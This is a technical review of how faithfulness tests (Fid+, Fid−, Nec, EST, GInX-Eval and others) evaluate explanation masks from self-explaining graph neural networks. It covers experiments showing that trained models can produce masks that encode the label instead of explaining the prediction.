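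A faithfulness test can delete an edge or just block the message it carries, and the two can give different results. If a node averages the messages from three neighbours, deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight from one third to 1, while blocking the two messages leaves it at one third. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always agree in a network such as GIN, which simply sums messages. For other networks, their results also depended on whether they deleted an edge in one direction or both. With GCN on the BA-2Motifs dataset, they found a clear advantage from using the same operation to build and test a ranking when they deleted both directions together, but not when they treated the two directions separately.

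Two of the necessity tests, Fid+ and RFid+, are more systematically flawed because they don't penalize a mask for including useless edges. If eight useless edges are added to a mask with one edge that matters and one that doesn't, Fid+ still deletes the important edge and RFid+ still deletes it with the same probability, say 0.3, so neither score changes. The added edges do affect Nec, because it deletes a fixed number of edges. If that number is one, the chance of deleting the important edge falls from 1/2 to 1/10.

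Azzolin and colleagues confirmed this with GSAT on Motif2. When they enlarged the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, RFid+ rose only from 18 to 21, while Nec fell from 54 to 34. The fixed number of deleted edges has to be based on the average graph size in the dataset. If it were 10% of each graph's own edges, the test would delete one of two highlighted edges in a ten-edge graph but both in a twenty-edge graph, and the same mask would look more necessary in the larger graph.

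### Masks known to be misleading

Researchers had mostly validated faithfulness tests by checking that scores got worse as they randomised an explanation, or by comparing the scores with human-defined explanations. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) instead built masks they knew were unfaithful and counted how many each test caught. Because a mask can encode the label, they could train models to classify graphs correctly while highlighting preselected nodes that were irrelevant to the task.

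They did this with GSAT, DIR and SMGNN on four datasets. The models highlighted the green or violet node in RBGV, background patches in the digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms in Mutag, and a comma or full stop in the SST2P sentences. In ten of the 12 combinations, accuracy stayed within about two points of a normally trained model's. In the other two it rose, from 90% to 95% for SMGNN on the digits and from 42% to 95% for DIR. The masks matched the chosen nodes closely in every case except SMGNN on the sentences, where the test sentences were much shorter than the training ones.

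To compare the tests on one scale, Azzolin and colleagues used the rejection ratio, the share of explanations that a test marks as unfaithful. For a sufficiency test it is

$$\text{rejection ratio} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(G,R) \in D} \ \max_{G'}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(G') \neq f(G)\}$$

$D$ is the set of graphs with their explanations, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. A test may try up to 50 altered graphs $G'$ for each explanation, and it rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction. A shift to near-total uncertainty also counts as a change. Necessity tests instead reject a mask if an alteration leaves the prediction unchanged.

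### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues trace the failures of earlier tests to the narrow range of changes that each one makes. Their own test, the Extension Sufficiency Test or EST, considers every subgraph that contains the explanation:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

A score of zero means that no deletion outside the explanation affects the output. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so in practice the test samples up to a fixed number of them. Each sample keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other node and each remaining edge with a probability of one half.

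We can apply the tests to the earlier RBGV model, which highlights the green node to encode label 0 (including ties) and the violet node to encode label 1. With five red nodes and three blue ones, it predicts 0 and highlights the green node.

| Altered graph | Red and blue nodes | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green node alone | 0 and 0 | 0 | Fid− accepts the mask |
| All nodes, most edges deleted | 5 and 3 | 0 | RFid− accepts it |
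| Green node with the rest of another graph labelled 0 | for example, 40 and 30 | 0 | Suf accepts it |
| Everything except the green node | 5 and 3 | undecided | Fid+ accepts it |
| Green and violet nodes, one red, three blue | 1 and 3 | 1 | EST rejects it |

In the last row, dropping the violet node as well would leave the extractor with nothing to select for label 1. The classifier would then be undecided, which also leads to a rejection.

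The fourth row shows why Azzolin and colleagues consider necessity tests unsuitable for detecting this failure. The classifier gets its answer from the green node, so removing that node changes the output even though the node is irrelevant to the counting. Requiring a mask to be both sufficient and necessary doesn't help either, since this mask passes both Fid− and Fid+.

### How many misleading masks the tests caught

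A test could catch every misleading mask by rejecting all masks. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues also trained models to highlight all the information needed for the task, which was every node of the majority colour in RBGV, or the whole digit and the patches around it. A good test should accept these masks. The table gives the rejection ratios in percent, with ranges across the three models.

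| Test | Misleading: colours | Misleading: digits | Misleading: Mutag | Misleading: sentences | Sufficient: colours | Sufficient: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1 | 1–22 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–1 | 1–15 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 76–93 | 35–86 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | – | – |
| Nec | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – | – | – |
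| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1 | 1–7 |

Suf got the colour task almost exactly backwards because of how it swaps complements. It takes the new complement from a graph with the same label. If the mask highlights only the green node, all the red and blue nodes come from a graph that also has label 0, so the prediction stays at 0. If the mask highlights all five red nodes, the test keeps those five and might bring in 30 blue ones from a larger graph, which reverses the majority. Rejecting the second mask is correct by Suf's own standard, since enough added blue nodes can outnumber any set of red ones. But a user who relied on Suf would trust the green node and distrust the red ones.

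Fid+ rejected only 4% to 5% of the misleading masks on Mutag. Deleting the highlighted carbons or hydrogens removes a large part of most molecules, so the prediction usually changed, which under Fid+ counts as evidence that those atoms were the reason for it. Counterfactual fidelity, which scrambles the mask's scores, rejected 5% to 50% of the misleading masks on the colour task, depending on the model.

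EST was the most reliable overall, but it missed about half the misleading masks on the colour task. The misses come from random sampling, not from the test's definition. A full search would reject the green mask in any graph with at least one blue node, because keeping that node and no red ones gives blue the majority. We can estimate how often sampling should miss by assuming that the prediction changes whenever the majority does. With five red nodes and three blue ones, about 14% of random subgraphs have more blue than red, so 50 attempts will almost certainly find one. With 60 red and 40 blue, only 1.8% do, and 50 attempts find one about 59% of the time. With 70 red and 30 blue, they almost never find one.

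This fits what Azzolin and colleagues saw when they raised the budget for GSAT on this task. EST's rejection ratio rose steadily to about 65%, while the other tests either didn't improve or levelled off around 17%. Choosing subgraphs more cleverly might help more than drawing extra ones. In the graph with 70 red nodes and 30 blue ones, adding one random red or blue node back to the green and violet ones would reverse the majority three times out of ten.

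EST takes the largest change instead of the average, which matters in this example. In the graph with 60 red nodes, an average over random subgraphs would record less than 2% of a complete reversal, which a user could easily dismiss.

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, with an unlimited budget, EST would accept every prime implicant explanation and reject any minimal explanation that is not also one. They leave open whether a prime implicant explanation can be degenerate.

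### A mask that looks right

Most users would be suspicious of a mask that highlights background patches or punctuation marks, but one that highlights what they expect is harder to question. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corner patches of each digit image to match its label, then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight the digit but not the corners. The masks matched the textbook explanation with F1 scores of 99%.

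The models still depended on the corners. Swapping in the colours of another digit cut accuracy from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. The models also needed the digit, since blacking it out cut accuracy to about 9%, no better than guessing among ten digits. So the masks showed one thing the models used but left out another that was just as important.

EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's masks and 54% of GSAT's. Fid− did nearly as well, with 51% and 45%, but RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's and only 16% of GSAT's. RFid− deletes edges but no nodes, so the model could still use the coloured corners. These masks would have scored almost perfectly on any comparison with the expected explanation.

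### Graphs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that they all run the model on graphs it did not see in training. If a prediction changes after a deletion, the deleted part may have mattered, or the model may have responded oddly to a strange (out-of-distribution) graph.

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) illustrates the problem using toxic molecules from Mutag. Given only the fragments that explain the toxicity, a trained network computed vectors that lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The network could therefore call a fragment non-toxic even if that fragment was the real reason for its original prediction. As a result, random masks got higher sufficiency scores on BA-2Motifs than any of the explanation methods the paper compared. On one set of digits, the best scores went to masks that deliberately reversed the correct ones.

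Their remedy is to let the model get used to the altered graphs. They delete the top share $t$ of edges from every graph, train the network a little further on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t)$$

If accuracy still falls after the extra training, the deleted edges contained information that the network could not recover elsewhere. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards rankings that put those edges first:

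$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.8} (1 - t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big]$$

If deleting the first tenth of the edges raises the error by 0.5 and further deletions don't change it, EdgeRank is 0.5. If the same increase comes only when the share of edges deleted goes from 80% to 90%, EdgeRank is 0.1.

Amara and colleagues checked the method on synthetic graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Without the extra training, accuracy fell even when they deleted the least important edges first, so the drop showed only that the graphs were unlike the training data. With the extra training, accuracy held up when they deleted those edges first and fell sharply when they deleted the correct ones. On most of their datasets, however, deleting random edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the correct ones. Several well-known explainers did no better than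 random. GSAT was roughly level with both the random and the correct masks, and because the test can't separate those two, it is of little use for judging GSAT.

GInX-Eval also measures something different from faithfulness, because further training changes the network whose mask we wanted to check. Suppose a model for Spurious-Motif predicts from the base of the graph, and its mask correctly highlights the base. If we delete the base from every graph, the retrained network can learn to use the attached shape instead. If it does, accuracy stays high and the faithful mask gets a bad score. The deletions can even reveal the label. If we deleted every node of the majority colour from each RBGV graph, only the minority colour would remain, and a retrained network could infer the label from those nodes. The mask would look uninformative even though it contained everything the original model needed.

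Azzolin and colleagues keep the model fixed. They argue that nobody without access to the model or its training data can tell whether a prediction changed because the graph was strange or because the test removed something that mattered. They therefore prefer a test that sometimes rejects a faithful mask to one that accepts a misleading one.

That is a reasonable policy for an auditor, but their evidence on false alarms is limited. EST accepted nearly all the sufficient masks on the colour and digit tasks, but those masks were large. They covered most of the coloured nodes or the entire digit with its surroundings, so the test had relatively little left to delete. When a mask highlights only a few atoms, EST deletes about half of everything else, which produces much stranger graphs. Mutag had no such check, and nobody knows exactly what a model needs there. Some of the 94% to 97% of masks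 that EST rejected on Mutag might have failed because they were small, even if they weren't misleading. Running EST on models known to rely on a small group of atoms, and known to highlight it, would show how often it rejects masks for being small.

A mask can also pass EST when it is too large, for example when it contains the right atoms and a dozen irrelevant ones. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Nec can detect the extra atoms, so the two tests are more useful together than either is alone. However, a mask that adds the green node to all five red ones would pass both tests if Nec happened to delete only edges between red nodes that the model used.

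Older tests remain in use despite these problems. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) scores its explanations with Fid+ and Fid−, and replaces the features of masked nodes with those of other nodes in the same graph to keep the structure intact. It warns that unfamiliar graphs may still distort the scores, so it uses them only to compare methods under identical conditions. The comparison is still distorted if some methods produce less familiar graphs than others, for example by highlighting scattered nodes.

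### Two evaluation frameworks from 2026

Recent frameworks combine several tests. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, reviewed 19 earlier works. Sixteen of them measured sufficiency, but 14 of those did not account for out-of-distribution graphs.

Proszewska and Siddharth also point out that scores based on changes in a model's output are unreliable for comparing different models. Suppose one model gives "soluble" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60, and a deletion lowers both to 0.45. The first probability falls by 0.54 and the second by 0.15, yet both models change their prediction. This matters for built-in masks because each mask is part of a different model, whereas several post-hoc explainers can be applied to the same model. The rejection ratio largely avoids this problem by counting changed predictions.

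Proszewska and Siddharth's framework, AIM, has ten measures. Two compare explanations with known correct answers. Five assess explanations of single predictions: sufficiency, necessity, stability under slight changes to nodes, stability under slight changes to edges, and consistency across conditions such as different random starting values. The other three assess general patterns that a model has learned. AIM leaves out sparsity because rewarding short explanations can favor methods that omit something important. Proszewska and Siddharth applied AIM mainly to networks that compare graphs with learned patterns, so how well it works on masks remains to be shown.

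Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight post-hoc explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, extends the random baseline of Christiansen and colleagues from a single subgraph to a whole ranking. It deletes edges in the explainer's order and in a random order, and records how often the explainer's order has done more damage:

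$$\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{C_{\text{explainer}}(k) < C_{\text{random}}(k)\}$$

$C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ deletions, and $K$ is how many deletions in the explainer's order it takes to change the prediction, up to 100. The score is an average over many random orders. For edges in node classification, Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's gradients, scored 0.87, GNNExplainer scored 0.54, and GraphMask scored 0.43.

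Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random ranking, but they count ties as failures. If the explainer's order beats the order it is compared with at one step, loses at another and ties at two, its pertinence is 0.25, even though the two orders did equally well. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that an explainer is worse than random.

They also measure stability, meaning whether an explainer gives the same answer twice, and effective compactness, the number of changes needed to alter the prediction. The green mask in RBGV would probably score very well on a version of these measures for nodes. The model always selects the same node for the same graph, and deleting that one node leaves the classifier undecided, so the mask would look stable, compact and pertinent.

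AIM's stability measures would not catch the misleading mask either, because the selected node changes only when the majority colour does. Its sufficiency measure could catch it if the alterations changed which colour was more common. Its consistency measure could also catch it if the researchers trained several copies of the model and one used the green node for label 0 while another used the violet one.

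## Whether misleading masks arise in ordinary training

To benchmark faithfulness tests, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to produce misleading masks. They also trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN normally, without specifying which nodes to highlight. Some of these models still highlighted green and violet nodes, background patches or punctuation marks while classifying most graphs correctly.

### Four datasets and a preference for small masks

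The experiment used the same four datasets as the benchmark: 5,000 RBGV colour graphs, the handwritten digits, 4,337 Mutag molecules and the SST2P sentences. The sentences come from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and each word is a node. The researchers removed the existing commas and full stops, then added one comma and one full stop to every sentence as isolated nodes with fixed vectors.

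They chose settings that favoured small masks without costing much accuracy. They then ran EST and two older sufficiency tests on the masks.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | EST rejects (%) | Fid− rejects (%) | RFid− rejects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Colours | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Colours | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
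| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutag | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutag | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The table omits DIR on the digits and on Mutag because its accuracy, 20% and 54% respectively, was too low for its masks to be worth testing.

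### What the failed masks highlighted

One run of SMGNN on the colour graphs produced masks close to the code in the theorem. It highlighted the green and violet nodes in graphs with label 0 and gave every node a score of zero in graphs with label 1. The theorem excludes empty masks, but an empty mask can signal a label as well as a violet node can, and it has no size penalty. In the graphs with label 0, EST rejected 99% of the masks and Fid− rejected none, because the green and violet nodes alone still count as a tie.

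RFid− rejected 98% of the same masks, even though it deletes only edges, which doesn't change how many nodes are red or blue. When the researchers planted the code in SMGNN, RFid− rejected none of its masks. The normally trained network's count evidently depended on the edges, although the correct rule doesn't. The high rejection ratios therefore confirm that something outside the mask affected the prediction, but they are partly due to the network's fragile way of counting.

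GSAT behaved differently on this task. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues illustrate, it highlighted roughly one red node for label 0 and one blue node for label 1. This is the smallest mask that keeps the label, which is what GSAT's loss should favour. The colours are relevant, so the mask isn't degenerate in the strict sense, but a user could conclude that a single blue node is enough for label 1. EST rejected 59% of this run's masks, while Fid− rejected 1% and RFid− none. GSAT may not have used a code. Its penalty pulls the scores of unselected nodes towards 0.3 instead of 0, so the classifier could still have counted those nodes.

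SMGNN classified 87% of the digit images correctly, but its masks had an average AUC of 43%, slightly worse than random. In all six examples from one run, the mask highlighted background patches and EST rejected it. This is the best evidence that misleading masks can arise in ordinary training, because nobody added the background patches to make a code possible.

The cause may still have been a leak instead of a code, because the digit could have reached the classifier as a faint signal that later layers amplified. On this dataset, SMGNN sometimes scored every node below 0.5, so the researchers stretched each image's scores to run from 0 to 1 before selecting the highest. The network also used batch normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard range and can undo a uniformly low score.

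For the sentences, Azzolin and colleagues show six masks from one run of DIR. The three for label 0 highlight the comma and full stop. EST rejected two of these, while Fid− and RFid− accepted all three. The masks for label 1 often highlight stop words, such as "the" and "of". The stop words could carry information about the label, because their vectors come from a language model that takes the whole sentence into account. The comma and full stop have the same vectors in every sentence, so they contain no such information.

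The Mutag results are harder to interpret. GSAT and SMGNN highlighted carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen atoms, which are weak evidence of the label on their own, but EST may have rejected some of these masks just for being small. A more revealing example is that SMGNN gave the same explanation for two molecules from different classes. If the classifier had received only the highlighted atoms, it would have given both molecules the same label, so either the model misclassified one of them or information not shown in the picture reached the classifier.

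### Masks that passed

GSAT's masks identified the digits with an AUC of 82.5%. In the examples, they highlighted the whole digit and a few background patches. EST rejected one of the six examples and 2.4% of the masks overall. SMGNN did well on the sentences. It highlighted emotional words, and none of the three tests rejected any of the six examples.

GSAT's 0% on the sentences is not a success. GSAT gave every word a score close to 1, although its penalty pulls scores towards 0.7. The researchers counted scores above 0.9 as part of the explanation, so the mask included the whole sentence. Such a mask left EST nothing to delete and doesn't show which words mattered.

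### How much the sparsity settings explain

The researchers changed the settings for some models much more than for others:

| Dataset | GSAT | DIR: share of nodes kept | SMGNN: size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | no change | 50% → 1% | no change |
| Digits | no change | 80% → 10% | 100 times stronger |
| Mutag | no change | 50% → 1% or 10% (the paper gives both) | 100 times stronger |
| Sentences | no change | 60% → 10% | no change |

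On the colour dataset, the researchers kept SMGNN's size penalty the same but made its penalty on intermediate scores ten times stronger and added batch normalisation. SMGNN's masks passed only on the sentence dataset, which was also the only one where they left the model unchanged.

DIR was set to keep only 1% of each graph, which made a sufficient mask impossible on most colour graphs. Suppose a graph has 60 blue nodes, 40 red ones, one green and one violet. A mask needs at least 41 blue nodes, about 40% of the graph, to guarantee a blue majority. DIR's usual share of 50% allows that many, but a share of 1% allows only one node. Accuracy still fell only from 99.8% to 98.0%, so high accuracy does not show that a mask is sufficient.

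The 10% setting is less likely to explain the failure on the sentences. In a 20-word sentence, 10% is two words, which is enough for a phrase such as "deeply moving". DIR could have highlighted informative words, but it highlighted punctuation instead.

Strong sparsity can't explain every failure, because GSAT ran with its ordinary settings throughout and EST still rejected most of GSAT's masks on the colours and Mutag. Azzolin and colleagues don't report rejection ratios for DIR and SMGNN at their ordinary settings, so we can't tell how much the changed settings contributed to those models' failures.

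Tai and colleagues' 2026 study of self-inconsistency made a more systematic comparison, varying SMGNN's size penalty on BA-2Motifs and measuring how closely changes in an edge's score followed changes in the scores of neighbouring edges. At the strongest penalty, the scores of important edges could follow their neighbours' scores even more closely than those of unimportant edges did. A developer would notice the sharp drop in accuracy at that penalty, but would have had no such warning on the colours, where SMGNN was 98.9% accurate.

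Weak penalties cause the opposite problem, leaving the redundant edges that Tai and colleagues described in 2025. A developer therefore has to choose a penalty strength that avoids both problems, and accuracy is a poor indicator of either.

### Differences between training runs

The results varied widely between random seeds. For SMGNN on the colours, Fid− rejected an average of 54% of the masks, with a standard deviation of 45 points, so it may have rejected nearly every mask in some runs and accepted nearly every one in others. EST varied less, with a standard deviation of 20 points. On the digits, SMGNN's mask AUC had a standard deviation of 18.5 points, so some runs probably ranked the digit above the background.

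Azzolin and colleagues also left out two runs on the sentences. One was a DIR run with much lower accuracy, and the other was an SMGNN run in which every score collapsed to zero. Anyone who had trained SMGNN only once and got that result would have had a useless explanation.

They describe in detail only masks from single runs and don't report how many runs ended in a code. EST's rejection ratio doesn't give that number because it also counts masks that are merely incomplete. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce misleading masks, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

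### Replies and possible remedies

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest results are again those of Tai and colleagues, who tested GSAT and SMGNN on the same family of molecules and found much better masks. SMGNN's masks had an AUC of 98.1% on Mutagenicity with an average edge score of only 20%, so a small mask can still be a good one.

The two groups' results for Fid− are strikingly different:

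| Model | Tai and colleagues (%) | Azzolin and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 1.1 | 50.7 |
| SMGNN | 1.7 | 61.9 |

Much of the gap may come from how each group turned scores into an explanation. Tai and colleagues reran the model on the soft mask, in which an edge with a score of 0.7 still carries messages. Azzolin and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges and deleted every GSAT node that scored below 0.9. The soft test is easier to pass because more of the original graph remains, while the hard test is closer to what a user sees in a picture of the selected atoms. The groups may also have used different sets of molecules, since GSAT's accuracy was 92% in one study and 81% in the other.

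Tai and colleagues proposed self-consistency training in 2026 to make masks more faithful, but it would not necessarily remove a code. Suppose an extractor highlights the violet node because blue nodes outnumber red ones, and the soft mask reduces every red and blue node to the same low weight. When the extractor is applied to the masked graph, the blue nodes still have more total weight than the red ones, so it highlights the violet node again, and the mask is fully self-consistent but just as misleading.

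The experiment also bears on two remedies from research on text. The first is to add a third network that reads the left-out words. Azzolin and colleagues say that DIR includes a similar safeguard. DIR still produced degenerate masks, although a share of 1% was hardly a fair test. The second remedy is to have the extractor and classifier share one network, as they do in GSAT. GSAT's masks were also misleading on the colours, but its illustrated run used red and blue nodes, while those of DIR and SMGNN used green or violet ones. This difference is weak evidence that sharing a network makes an arbitrary code less likely.

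### From test datasets to scientific models

The evidence comes from one research group and covers three models and four fairly small datasets. In two of the datasets, the researchers had placed nodes that could serve as a code. Those nodes have no edges, so a GNN that passed messages only between neighbours could not have produced the same codes.

In a seminar in May 2026, Azzolin and colleagues said that their insights carry over to graph transformers and to graph foundation models, which are large models trained for many graph tasks. They don't test either in their paper, but they do argue there that the problem extends to labelling single nodes. For example, if a node's label depends on whether it has more red or blue neighbours, an extractor could again signal the answer with a green or violet node.

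An audit of masks that scientists already use, such as those in toxicity models, would better show how serious the problem is. Auditors could retrain each model many times with its published settings and look for fragments whose selection predicts the label better than their presence does. Suppose a model highlights a carbon atom in 90 of 100 toxic molecules and in none of 100 harmless ones, but all 200 molecules contain such an atom. The atom's presence can't distinguish toxic molecules from harmless ones, so the information must come from whether the model highlights it.

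Such a pattern would not prove that the mask is a code, because a fragment may be toxic only next to another group. Chemists could then design valid molecules that keep the highlighted fragment and change the rest. If the predictions changed, that would show the mask had left out something the model used. Counting how many retrained copies of the model failed this test would show how often training produces misleading masks.
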